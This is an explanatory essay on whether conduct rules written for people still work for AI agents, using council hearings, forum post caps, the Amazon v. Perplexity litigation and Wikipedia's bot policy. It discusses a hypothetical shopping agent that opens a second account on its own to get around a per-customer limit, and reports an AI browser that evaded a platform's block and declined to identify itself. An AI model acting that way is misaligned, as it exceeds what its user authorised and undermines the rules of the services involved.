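# Do conduct rules written for human users transfer to AI participants?

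## What conduct rules assume about people

A conduct rule is a written or customary rule about how members of a community or users of a service may behave, such as "stay on topic", "one account per person" or "wait your turn". Forums, encyclopedias, software projects, shops and public bodies all rely on such rules, which were made with people in mind. AI agents now post, edit, argue, buy and complain in the same places. Some of the rules work just as well for them, but others fail even when the agent follows them exactly, usually because the rule depended on a fact about people that nobody thought to write down.

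An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT) that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. Definitions vary, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and found that all of them include autonomy, roughly the capacity to act without outside direction. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and warn that rule-makers who ignore this risk holding very different agents to the same standards, creating needless barriers for some and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

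An AI participant is an agent that acts in a shared space as a member or user would, for example by posting, editing, voting or buying. Its operator is the person or firm that starts it under an account and can stop it, such as a café owner who has an agent answer the café's online reviews. Its developer is the company that builds the model or agent product.

A rule transfers if, applied unchanged to AI participants, it still serves the purpose it served among people. This standard is stricter than obedience, because AI participants could follow a rule that no longer serves its purpose, as the example of a public hearing will show.

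### Drafting tools, bots and agents

A person who asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and posts it is still the participant, because they decided to speak and will be embarrassed if the post is wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend this kind of help in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*. They argue that the rich have long hired people to turn their ideas into good prose, and that AI offers the same help to everyone, including scientists whose first language is not English. They object when a lobbyist uses AI to write many letters and passes them off as the opinions of separate citizens. A lobbyist's letter and a real citizen's might read exactly alike, so a rule about the text cannot separate them.

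A bot is any automated account or program. Before language models, it was usually a script that repeated one fixed task, such as posting the weather every morning, and whoever wrote the script made all the decisions in advance. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that trading programs on financial exchanges execute strategies their firms have already fixed, so such a market is a society of the firms and not of the programs. A rule for old-style bots can therefore address the human behind the script, as Wikipedia's bot policy broadly does.

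With an agent, the operator settles much less beforehand. If an operator tells an agent to build support for a new bike lane, the agent picks the forums, writes the posts, and decides whom to answer and when to stop. The operator may never read any of the posts. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that an organisation can normally explain what happened by naming the person who approved it, and that rules on authority, negligence and consent assume such a person exists. Even people who think users should be free to delegate their posting to an agent have to say who approved the posts.

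The borders between these cases are soft. Someone who approves forty drafts a minute without reading them is a drafter in name only.

### Costs that work like laws

The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that the expense and difficulty of an act can protect people as well as a law does, until technology removes those barriers.

Surden builds on Lawrence Lessig, who listed four things that restrain behaviour: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making an act more burdensome. Some structural barriers are deliberate, like a fence. Others are "latent", meaning that nobody designed them and they follow from the limits of the technology of the day.

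His main illustration is the paper court file. A single case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, some of which contain social security numbers or bank details. The files were public, but anyone who wanted those numbers had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. When courts put searchable records on the web, the people named in the files lost that protection about as completely as if a legislature had repealed it.

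The protection a structural barrier gives tends to disappear abruptly, and Surden explains why. A law is easy to break, and it deters through the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the punishment. Lowering one of those a little lowers deterrence a little. With a structural barrier, almost nobody does the thing while the barrier is in place, and almost anybody can once it is gone. The same thing happened with copyright. Copying a book was once slow and expensive, and copyright law could rely on that until photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made copying easy. Surden reads the digital locks that followed as a deliberate attempt to rebuild the old barrier.

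But he does not recommend rebuilding every barrier, because barriers block good conduct as well as bad. When technology removes one, he proposes a principle of "least constraint", which means continuing to prevent the behaviour known to be harmful and permitting the rest.

Surden's argument, which was about privacy and radio tags on groceries, extends fairly easily to conduct rules. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the output. Schneier and Sanders describe the general pattern as a system that "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume", and they also find it in courts, academic journals and newspaper letters pages. By this account, the Clarkesworld submitters were mostly people using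 a drafting tool, so a human still had to find the magazine and send the story, which an agent can also do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, puts legal and practical barriers on a single scale, from things that happen automatically, through things that are legal but annoying to get, to things that are physically impossible. An activity can become easier while its legal status stays the same.

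*Privacy Nicks* (2024) reports that, according to the common wisdom about new privacy rules, the law repairs such damage by itself. It cites the law professor Orin Kerr's theory of "equilibrium adjustment", which says that when a new tool threatens to expand or contract police power, courts change the level of constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance. That theory is about judges and the police, but a forum or a town council has no judge watching over its speaking rules, so somebody there has to notice that a burden the rules relied on has disappeared.

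### Three minutes each

Suppose a council lets anyone speak at its public hearings for three minutes each. The rule would allow 500 people to speak, which would take 25 hours. In practice perhaps thirty turn up, and the council finishes in an hour and a half. Speakers have to travel to the hall and sit through six other items first, and most residents would rather stay at home. Travel and waiting limit the total speaking time, while the three-minute rule only divides it among the people who come.

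Suppose the council then adds a video link that agents can use, and one operator registers 500 agents. They all follow the rule, waiting their turn, keeping to the subject and stopping on time, but the hearing is still ruined. Lee and colleagues expect something similar in experimental agent societies, where a turn-taking protocol that works for a few agents may break down at scale as agents learn to get in first by flooding the channel. The council's hearing would be ruined even if no agent learned to do this.

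Because people had to give up an evening to attend, councillors could also take a full room as a sign that the public cared. Five hundred registrations from one operator are very little evidence of public concern.

On the other hand, travel and waiting always kept out some people who should have been heard. A nurse on the night shift never got to speak, and an agent that reads out the nurse's statement is a clear improvement. Requiring everyone to come in person again would lose that benefit, so least constraint favors a narrower rule, such as one slot per resident, whether a person or an agent fills it. That rule stops the operator with 500 agents, but not 500 real residents who each send an agent because it takes no effort. The council would then be back at 25 hours even though nobody is cheating, and it would need a cap on the whole evening and a fair way to allocate the slots, such as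 a lottery.

### How AI participants differ

Rules also depend on facts other than costs. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) observed that social, moral and legal life as a whole depends on the contingent fact that people do not change shape too fast for others to recognise them as the same individual over time. He also imagined people with shells like giant land crabs, who were immune to attack and could draw food from the air. They would not need rules against violence and theft in the way we do. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart added that no one is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, since "even the strongest must sleep at times".

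Hart was writing only about the few rules that no society can survive without. The speaking rules of a forum or a hearing depend on much more local facts, which are easier to change than people's physical vulnerability.

Four differences come up most often in arguments over whether human rules suit AI participants: scale, tirelessness, perceived authority and persuasive reach. One operator can run a great many agents at once without recruiting people. An agent does not tire, so it can keep up an argument long after its human opponents have stopped. Readers may give a fluent machine answer more weight than they would give a stranger's. One system can also talk to thousands of people separately and fit its case to each. Scale and tirelessness follow from how the software runs, but authority and persuasion depend on how human readers react, which has to be tested by experiment.

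Disputes also repeatedly involve unclear identity. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that human institutions treat identity, skill, ownership and obligation as one bundle because they come together in a person. In an agent they can be separated. An operator can copy an agent's skill without copying its account or history, and an agent may exist for only one task. Gurney and Morstatter built a simulation with eight customers, sixteen suppliers and an exact copy of each supplier's route-planning software. The originals and copies completed 64 jobs. Under one set of institutional rules, each copy counted as a new supplier, and the run ended with 40 economic participants. Under another, the copies counted only as licensed capacity, and there were 24. The technical record of the work was identical in both runs. The simulation was meant to show that both counts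 are coherent, not which is better. That is still a problem for the council, because "three minutes each" requires a number of speakers, which can't be determined by inspecting the software.

The other recurring problem is that AI participants have little exposure to penalties. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave compares Claude to a trusted professional, even though a professional can lose a licence or face a lawsuit and Claude can't. Kolt (2026) makes the wider claim that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all work poorly on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Operators do have money and reputations to lose, but how much that helps depends on whether anyone can find them.

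### A test for transfer

Surden closes his analysis with three questions for policymakers. What cost does the new technology reduce? What unwanted behaviour did that cost hold back? What else could hold it back while leaving the technology's other uses alone? His questions start from a technology. For conduct rules it is handier to start from the rule, and to let in facts that are not costs, such as a recognisable face or a fear of shame:

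1. What is the rule for?
2. Which fact about people made it work?
3. Does that fact hold for an AI participant?

A conduct rule transfers to AI agents if what it assumes about people is also true of them. For example, "Speak only on the item under discussion" keeps a hearing on its subject because speakers can tell what the subject is. Current agents can tell too, so the council can keep the rule unchanged.

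If a rule assumes something about people that does not hold for AI participants, but an amended rule would serve the same purpose, the rule transfers with a change. For example, a council's limit of three minutes per speaker would transfer if the council applied it per resident instead and capped the total speaking time for the evening.

A rule fails if no amendment would make it work for AI agents. Suppose a council bars anyone who disrupts a hearing from speaking for a year. This works on people because the clerk can recognize the offender and the offender wants to speak again. But an operator can replace a barred agent within a minute, under a new name. If the clerk can trace the agent to its operator, the council can amend the rule to bar the operator. Otherwise the ban doesn't work, and the council must protect its hearings some other way, possibly by admitting only humans.

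The first of the three questions is probably the hardest. As Surden notes, societies mostly come to rely on a latent cost without deciding to, so there is often no record of what anyone meant it to protect. One councillor may think the three-minute rule exists to give every speaker equal time, and another that it exists to get everyone home by ten. On the first view, the 500 agents violated nothing, since each speaker got equal time. The test will reveal that disagreement, but the councillors still have to settle it.

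Desai and Riedl (2026) ask how computer science can solve the problems that agents cause, "rather than trying to take rules for humans and impose them on software". For some rules this is surely the better approach. A booking system that issues one slot per resident works like Surden's fence, and it needs no penalty because no one can break the rule. But its programmer must first decide whether the slots belong to speakers or to residents, which depends on the rule's purpose.

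## Who is bound when an AI agent acts for someone

Suppose a shop limits heaters to two per customer, and Dana tells an AI agent to get enough heaters for her flat. The agent buys two on Dana's account, opens a second account under a slightly different name, and buys two more. Somebody has broken the shop's rule, but it is not obvious who, since Dana never asked for a second account.

The shop could hold any of four parties to the rule: the user, the operator, the developer or the agent itself. Dana is the user because she set the task. She is also the operator if the agent runs on her own laptop, but if a concierge firm runs it for her and a thousand other customers, the firm is the operator. Only the agent had the limit in view when the second order was placed.

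Dana agreed to the shop's terms and could lose her account, though she may not know about the second account until four heaters arrive. A concierge firm would see the same mistake across many customers and could switch the agent off. The developer could fix the fault for everyone at once, but it doesn't know about this shop's heater promotion. The agent has no money of its own, and the shop can't do much to it beyond shutting it out.

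Wikipedia's bot policy binds the operator. In August 2026, the first US appeals court to consider who is bound when an AI agent acts for someone decided it was the user, though its reasons depend on the wording of one statute and the technical design of one product.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI search company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon, the browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The Assistant carries these out in the browser, which then requests another page. According to the court's account, as described by the law firm WSGR, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity told Insurance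 Journal (2025) that login details stay on customers' own machines.

Amazon's main objection was that it could not tell the Assistant from a customer. Browsers normally send a short label, the user-agent string, which names the software making the request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon's complaint, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. In its cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that Comet did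 not let customers add a product to an existing delivery.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so an Amazon customer needs no further consent to shop through one. Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements than about making shopping easy. Amazon has a stake in the dispute because it runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a "Buy For Me" feature that lets people shop across brands without leaving Amazon's app.

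The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which carries criminal penalties and allows private lawsuits. Amazon could point to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have willingly shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case is pending. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that Comet had to stop making purchases on Amazon. The judge thought the question was close, but found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

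On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction. The district court had asked whether Amazon authorised the access, while the appeals court asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so it could not be the one accessing them. Nor did Perplexity access Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The court found that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). Power Ventures was different because that company's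 own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The judges were also cautious because courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling because, in its view, big companies too often use the hacking law against newcomers who offer helpful tools. In an April brief, summarised on the Knight Institute's page *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product.

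This reasoning suits a hacking statute better than it would suit a shop's rules. Suppose two agents buy the same charger for the same customer at the same speed. One works through the customer's browser, as Comet does, and the other runs in a data centre and contacts Amazon directly. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that the second design might make the developer the one who "accesses" the site. Yet both agents put the same load on Amazon's servers and skip the same advertisements. If a forum copied the court's test, whom its rules bound would depend on how the agent connected to the site, which moderators don't see.

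The court also left open what happens as agents make more decisions on their own. We can easily say Dana is the one shopping when she asks for a particular charger and the agent clicks through to it, but it is harder to say she opened a second account if the agent decided to open it.

### What the ruling left to contract

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and it was only estimating who would probably win, on an early record. WSGR lists claims that remain available in cases like this, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here, servers) and tortious interference (roughly, getting others to break their contracts). A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service.

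That footnote could matter more than the holding. In an earlier case, the company hiQ persuaded the same court that using automated tools to collect publicly available data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access. But the district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

But a contract binds whoever agreed to it, and with Amazon's terms that is primarily the customer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments below McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't liable. He dislikes both obvious answers. If site terms can create serious liability, people would have to research their permission to visit every service they use. If they can't, it is odd for the law to ignore such a clear refusal from a site owner. He also recalls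 Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. As he reads it, the brokers operated the software with RMG's help, and RMG still lost. So a court that looks closely at what a developer keeps doing after the sale might still hold the developer liable under some other law.

The older terms fit agents badly. Amazon's Conditions of Use, as Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quoted them in November 2025, prohibited "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and the use of account information "for the benefit of any third party". Both clauses seem written for automated visitors that work for somebody other than the customer, usually to collect data. An agent that buys Dana a charger on her own account breaks the first clause only if "robots" covers every kind of automation,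 and the second only if Perplexity counts as the one who benefits. Engadget concluded that Comet could violate both, depending on definitions.

Such clauses are common. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) includes eBay's 2026 user agreement, LinkedIn's and the New York Times's among its examples of terms that bar bots, automated access or password sharing. It also reports that the head of product at X threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access, so the user would bear the penalty.

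Since the ruling, Amazon has relied more on contract law. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later, Amazon began to block Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law. In the new complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August ruling relied on a description of what those servers do, so a mistake in that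 description could reopen the question of who accessed what.

In a popup, Amazon told people who had sent Muse to shop there that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The customer is therefore in breach, but Amazon shut out the agent. This is probably sensible for Amazon, since closing accounts would drive away buyers.

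In its public argument, Amazon treats the companies behind agents as parties in their own right. Its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept it when one declines to take part. Perplexity describes something closer to a customer with a better browser. Most of the dispute over who is bound depends on which comparison is right, because a delivery app, unlike a browser, has its own obligations to the restaurant.

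### The agent as the user's own means

Pattison and colleagues published the fullest defence of the browser picture in July 2026, a few weeks before the ruling. They propose three principles.

The first argument, from delegation, is that if people may use a service themselves, there should be a strong presumption that they may use it through an agent that acts for them. On this argument, the agent needs no entitlement of its own, because it only exercises one that the user already has. Similarly, when a patient cannot make medical decisions and has a surrogate to make them, turning away the surrogate amounts to turning away the patient.

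Services often forbid customers from lending their access to other people, as gyms do with membership cards, and this is widely accepted. Using an AI agent is different because a human borrower gets something they would otherwise have paid for, while an agent gets nothing and was never a potential customer. The agent is more like the user's preferred browser. The same reasoning limits the principle. An agent that collects training data for its developer while it shops for Dana has gone beyond what Dana delegated, so it loses the protection.

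Agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them, so that a platform can distinguish Dana's agent from a scraper using a stolen password. Platforms should disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why, so that Dana can tell whether her agent is bad at shopping or the site is quietly hindering it. On pages that people may read anonymously, an agent would only have to show that somebody has authorised it. A section below covers the separate question of whether the law should compel agents to disclose themselves at all.

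Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents to deal with concrete risks, on evidence from incidents or safety tests. The restriction must serve its aim, there must be no milder measure that would work, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties can justify restrictions, but keeping customers locked in or protecting the platform's own agent from competition can't. Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting advertising revenue can't either, since people may lawfully use ad blockers.

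Under these principles, both sides of the Amazon dispute can be faulted. Comet should have identified itself. Amazon's complaints about passwords could justify a restriction if the evidence supports them. Its complaint that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages looks much weaker, since a customer can ignore those too.

The principles work only if they are adopted together. In 2025, an agent that honestly identified itself to Amazon could expect Amazon to block it, so its user would lose the access that the delegation principle is supposed to secure. A shop, meanwhile, has little reason to admit agents it can't recognise, so either side would be foolish to go first. Pattison and colleagues accept that current law won't force this exchange of identification for access. They look mainly to legislation on common credentials and disclosure, with some help from consumer-protection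 enforcement against secret blocking.

### How well the case survives its objections

Server load is the most concrete problem. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. This figure is secondhand, comes from interested parties, and must vary a great deal with the task. But at that rate, if one visitor in twenty switched to an agent, the site's total traffic would nearly double. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court granted an injunction against a crawler responsible for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

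They answer that proportionality already allows restrictions based on cost, and that most of the present load comes from programs gathering training data, which the delegation principle would not protect. In 2025, those programs generated up to 32 times the traffic of users' agents on sites served by the network company Cloudflare, according to its data. The answer seems right, though limited. Twenty times the traffic is a reason to meter agents or charge for the excess, but a ban would usually fail the requirement that no milder measure would work.

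However, the figure does weaken the browser comparison. A user could make any one of the agent's page requests, but could not make all of them. The three-minute rule failed at the council hearing for a similar reason. Every speaker kept to the limit, but the rule did not limit the total.

Platforms also object that they own the servers. US law generally imposes no duty to help a competitor, and Pattison and colleagues concede that the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision (2004) would probably defeat an antitrust claim for access. They want the law changed, and they point out that it has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also operate between a site and its user. I find it hard to see why a shop owner should have less say over software than over delivery firms, but a ban on all software would shut out people who rely on screen readers, which is a reason to limit the owner's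 say. The comparison with screen readers and ad blockers is more persuasive for a dominant marketplace than for a small shop with one server.

Pattison and colleagues' reply on inequality is their least satisfying. Early experiments suggest that people with weaker agents lose out when they negotiate against stronger ones. Pattison and colleagues call this a concern, doubt it will be easy to solve, and note that platforms already hold a great deal of power over users. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who loses a negotiation to a better agent.

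Pattison and colleagues also address the fear that agents will overwhelm places built for people. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, edited Wikipedia articles and wrote new ones until the volunteers banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, which allow a platform to block agents where it can demonstrate harm. They would also let support groups and similar forums for humans exclude agents to preserve their character, but only as an exception that each space must justify concretely.

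### Where delegation stops

That may put the burden on the wrong party. The shop gets its money whether a person or an agent places the order, but people join a bereavement group for more than an efficient exchange of information. If Dana sends an agent, the other members tell their stories to a program and get generated sympathy back. They have lost something even if Dana reads a faithful summary that evening.

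The argument for delegation assumes that users can hand over any entitlement they have, but this is true of only some entitlements, if many. Dana can send a friend to collect a parcel, but a student can't send someone else to sit an exam, and a juror can't send a cousin to serve. Pattison and colleagues explain bans on human stand-ins by the free benefit the stand-in would get. That accounts for gym cards and newspaper subscriptions, but not for jury service, since the cousin would gain nothing from a week in court. The court bans substitutes because it wants the judgment of the particular person it selected, and that reason applies equally to an AI agent.

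The medical surrogate is also a weak analogy here. A surrogate decides for a patient who can't, while someone who sends an agent to a discussion usually could have gone and preferred not to.

A rough test is whether the community would accept a human delegate for the same act. Shops and libraries mostly would, so the presumption in favour of agents seems right for buying and reading. Shareholders often vote by proxy, so an agent that casts a shareholder's vote as instructed would not be very different. An online community that decides disputes by discussion among its members probably wouldn't let a member hire someone to argue and vote on their behalf. It would then have the same reason to refuse an agent, and shouldn't have to prove that any particular agent did harm.

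It also matters what the user delegates. The night-shift nurse whose agent reads a prepared statement to the council has delegated only the delivery, so the councillors still learn what the nurse thinks. If the nurse instead tells the agent to say something sensible about parking, they learn what a language model produces about parking. Similarly, a ballot that an agent casts on clear instructions still expresses the member's opinion, but if the agent decides how to vote, the ballot expresses that opinion only loosely, if at all.

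The test is too permissive where human delegates were acceptable only because they were rare. A forum's moderators may never have objected to the occasional member who posted through a secretary, but they might object strongly if every member did so.

### Duties for the agent itself

This leaves a practical gap, because neither Dana, the operator nor the developer is watching when the agent decides to open the second account. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this kind of gap by binding the agent directly. Developers would build agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve ask for them, especially in high-stakes settings such as government, and the law would place duties on the agents themselves. Current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, so nobody would need to translate statutes into code first. The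 law has done something similar before, when it placed duties on corporations.

The proposal is in tension with the Ninth Circuit's "tool, not a person", but the court was interpreting one word in one statute, and a legislature could word a statute differently. The main objection to the proposal is that legal duties usually work through what the duty-holder stands to lose. Unlike a corporation, an agent has no assets that a court can seize, and Kolt's doubt about whether incentives and enforcement work on agents applies here. An operator might also escape liability by blaming the agent. A law could prevent that by keeping the operator liable as well, but then it is unclear what the agent's own duty adds.

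The agent's duty might add a design standard. An agent that reliably refuses to break the law doesn't need the threat of a fine, and a court can recognise selling an agent that doesn't refuse as a failure by the developer. On this reading, the agent's duty is mostly the developer's.

The idea is harder to apply to conduct rules than to criminal law, because legislatures make criminal law in public, while a site owner writes the site's terms alone. An agent that obeyed every posted term would refuse to shop at Amazon, and any platform could abolish delegation by adding a sentence to its terms. But an agent that ignored posted terms would buy Dana four heaters despite the limit of two per customer. Somebody has to decide which terms an agent should obey without question, and the proportionality test is at least a candidate for making that decision. The two-per-customer limit would easily pass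 the test, while a ban on agents would need a reason.

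## Limits on speed and quantity

Dana's agent bought four heaters from a shop that allows two per customer by buying two through each of its two accounts. The shop counted accounts because it had no easy way to count customers. Forums, encyclopedias and ticket sellers mostly count accounts too. This works well enough among people, largely because hardly anyone comes near the limit.

### Why a cap works among people

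If a forum has 1,000 members and a cap of ten posts per member per day, it could get 10,000 posts a day, too many for anyone to follow. But if the average member writes half a post a day, the forum gets only 500. Most members stay well under the cap because they have jobs, get bored and need sleep. The cap restrains only a handful of people, such as two members in the middle of a quarrel.

Now 50 agents join, and each posts ten times a day because its operator told it to be as active as the rules permit. They add another 500 posts a day. The agents make up about 5% of the members and write half of the posts, without breaking any rule.

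Lowering the cap is only a partial remedy, because it also restricts active human members and operators can get around it. Suppose 50 of the human members are enthusiasts who write five posts a day each, 250 in all, and the other 950 write another 250 between them, with none writing more than two. A cap of two cuts the agents to 100 posts a day, but it also cuts the enthusiasts to 100. The agents' share falls from half to 22%, and the forum loses 150 posts a day from its keenest members, who may well be the ones who answer newcomers' questions. The same rule has an unequal effect on people and AI participants, because the enthusiasts have to accept the new cap while the agents' operators can open more accounts. With 250 accounts, the agents can again write 500 posts a day, compared with 350 from people.

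When a forum caps each account at *k* posts, an operator who opens *m* accounts can publish *k* × *m* posts. Human users nearly always had one account. Some ran a second account to agree with themselves, which forums have long had rules against, but they had to write that account's posts too. An operator of AI agents can add an account with only another email address and a little more computing.

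### Counting operators instead of accounts

The obvious fix is to limit each operator to *k* posts a day across all its accounts. Moderators then need to know which accounts belong to the same operator. Honest operators can declare their accounts. For the others, moderators have to infer the link from payment cards, network addresses or accounts that always become active at the same moment, and a determined operator can disguise all of these.

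A new identity also has to cost something, or one operator with fifty accounts simply becomes fifty operators with one account each. A phone number costs a few dollars and a verified passport a great deal more. (Checks that a human stands behind an account raise problems of their own, which belong with the rules on disclosure.)

The forum must also decide whom to count when a firm runs agents for other people. The concierge firm in Dana's case might have a thousand customers. If the firm counts as one operator, each customer gets one post every hundred days. If each customer counts separately, the firm's software may publish 10,000 posts a day. The second count is fairer to customers who have something to say, but the forum would then face the same problem as the council with 500 real residents who each sent an agent, and would also need to limit the total number of posts.

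Even if a forum counted operators perfectly, people could still let others use their names. But a per-operator cap changes *m* from the number of accounts someone can open to the number of people they can recruit. Recruiting is slow, and recruits tend to tell others about it.

### Wikipedia's bot policy

In 2002 a program called Rambot used census data to create Wikipedia articles on 33,000 American settlements, adding thousands a day. About 2,000 of them contained an error, according to Wikipedia's page on bot-created articles. A person who misread the census would probably have put errors in only a few dozen articles before somebody noticed.

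Wikipedia's bot policy is probably the oldest worked-out answer to this problem. The May 2024 English version gives three reasons for holding bots to high standards: they can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny than a human editor would give it, and a malfunctioning or misused bot may cause severe disruption.

Anyone who wants to run a bot must first describe the task on a public page, including how fast the bot will work and whether it will run continuously. Other editors comment, and then a group of technically skilled volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. The group approves the bot only if editors broadly agree that the task should be done, and the approval covers only that task. A completely new task usually needs a new request. Administrators may block an unapproved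 bot without further discussion.

The bot must have its own account, usually with a name that ends in "Bot", and its user page must prominently identify the operator. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage it causes. The policy treats bot accounts as alternative accounts of the operator. This deals with the *k* × *m* problem for operators who register, because ten bots with one owner count as one person with ten declared accounts.

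The norm is at most twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and for all but the most urgent tasks, the rate must be slow enough for people to review the edits. Twenty a minute is 28,800 a day, so this norm does very little to limit quantity. Under a separate rule, anyone who wants to create articles or other content pages on a large scale needs approval, even a person who is only using a tool to help. Editors never defined "large-scale", though no one opposed a suggestion that it mean anything more than 25 or 50 pages.

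The policy also has a clause on bot-like editing, which editors know by the shortcut MEATBOT. Under it, high-speed editing with semi-automated tools may count as bot editing in some cases, even when a human does it. Someone who accepts a script's suggestions forty times a minute could therefore need approval as if the script had run alone. The clause is a behaviour-based rule, triggered by what the account does regardless of who or what controls it. This is practical for moderators, who don't have to settle whether a person really looked at each edit. If an operator claims to have checked all 3,000 edits an agent made in an afternoon, that claim doesn't exempt them from the rule.

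The rules on declared accounts and operator responsibility transfer unchanged to agents built on language models. Prior approval transfers less well, because it assumes that a bot does one thing. If a script renames fifty categories correctly in its trial, it will almost certainly rename the next five thousand correctly too. But if an operator tells an agent to improve Wikipedia's coverage of Welsh railways, a trial shows only how it handled the articles it chose that week. The developer may also replace the underlying model a month later, so that the agent now running is not the one that was tested. The policy calls for discussion before larger changes to a bot, but the operator may not notice this one.

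The rule on context fits agents less well. Unsupervised bots may not make changes that would normally require human attention, and the policy's first example is correcting spelling mistakes. Unlike a simple script, a language model can usually tell a misspelling from a quotation that preserves one, so a strict reading bars agents from something they do well, along with nearly everything else an operator would want from them. There is an exception for tasks where the editors have accepted a known error rate, as they have for some bots that undo vandalism. That seems the natural route for agents, although somebody has to check enough edits to measure the error rate.

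### Lsjbot and volume with permission

Approval protects a community from volume it didn't agree to, but some communities have agreed to a great deal. Sverker Johansson's program Lsjbot, which does not use a language model, writes short articles about living things and places, mainly for the Swedish Wikipedia and the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. By 2014 it had written 2.7 million articles, at a rate of about 10,000 a day. That is about seven a minute, well within the English edition's norm of twenty edits a minute. Reading each new article for just one minute would have taken about 21 editors working eight hours a day, every day.

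When the Swedish Wikipedia passed one million articles in June 2013, the bot Lsjbot had written 454,000 of them, including the millionth. By February 2020, it had made more than 24 million of the 29.5 million edits on the Cebuano Wikipedia, where no human ranked among the ten most active editors. The Cebuano edition was by then the second largest Wikipedia.

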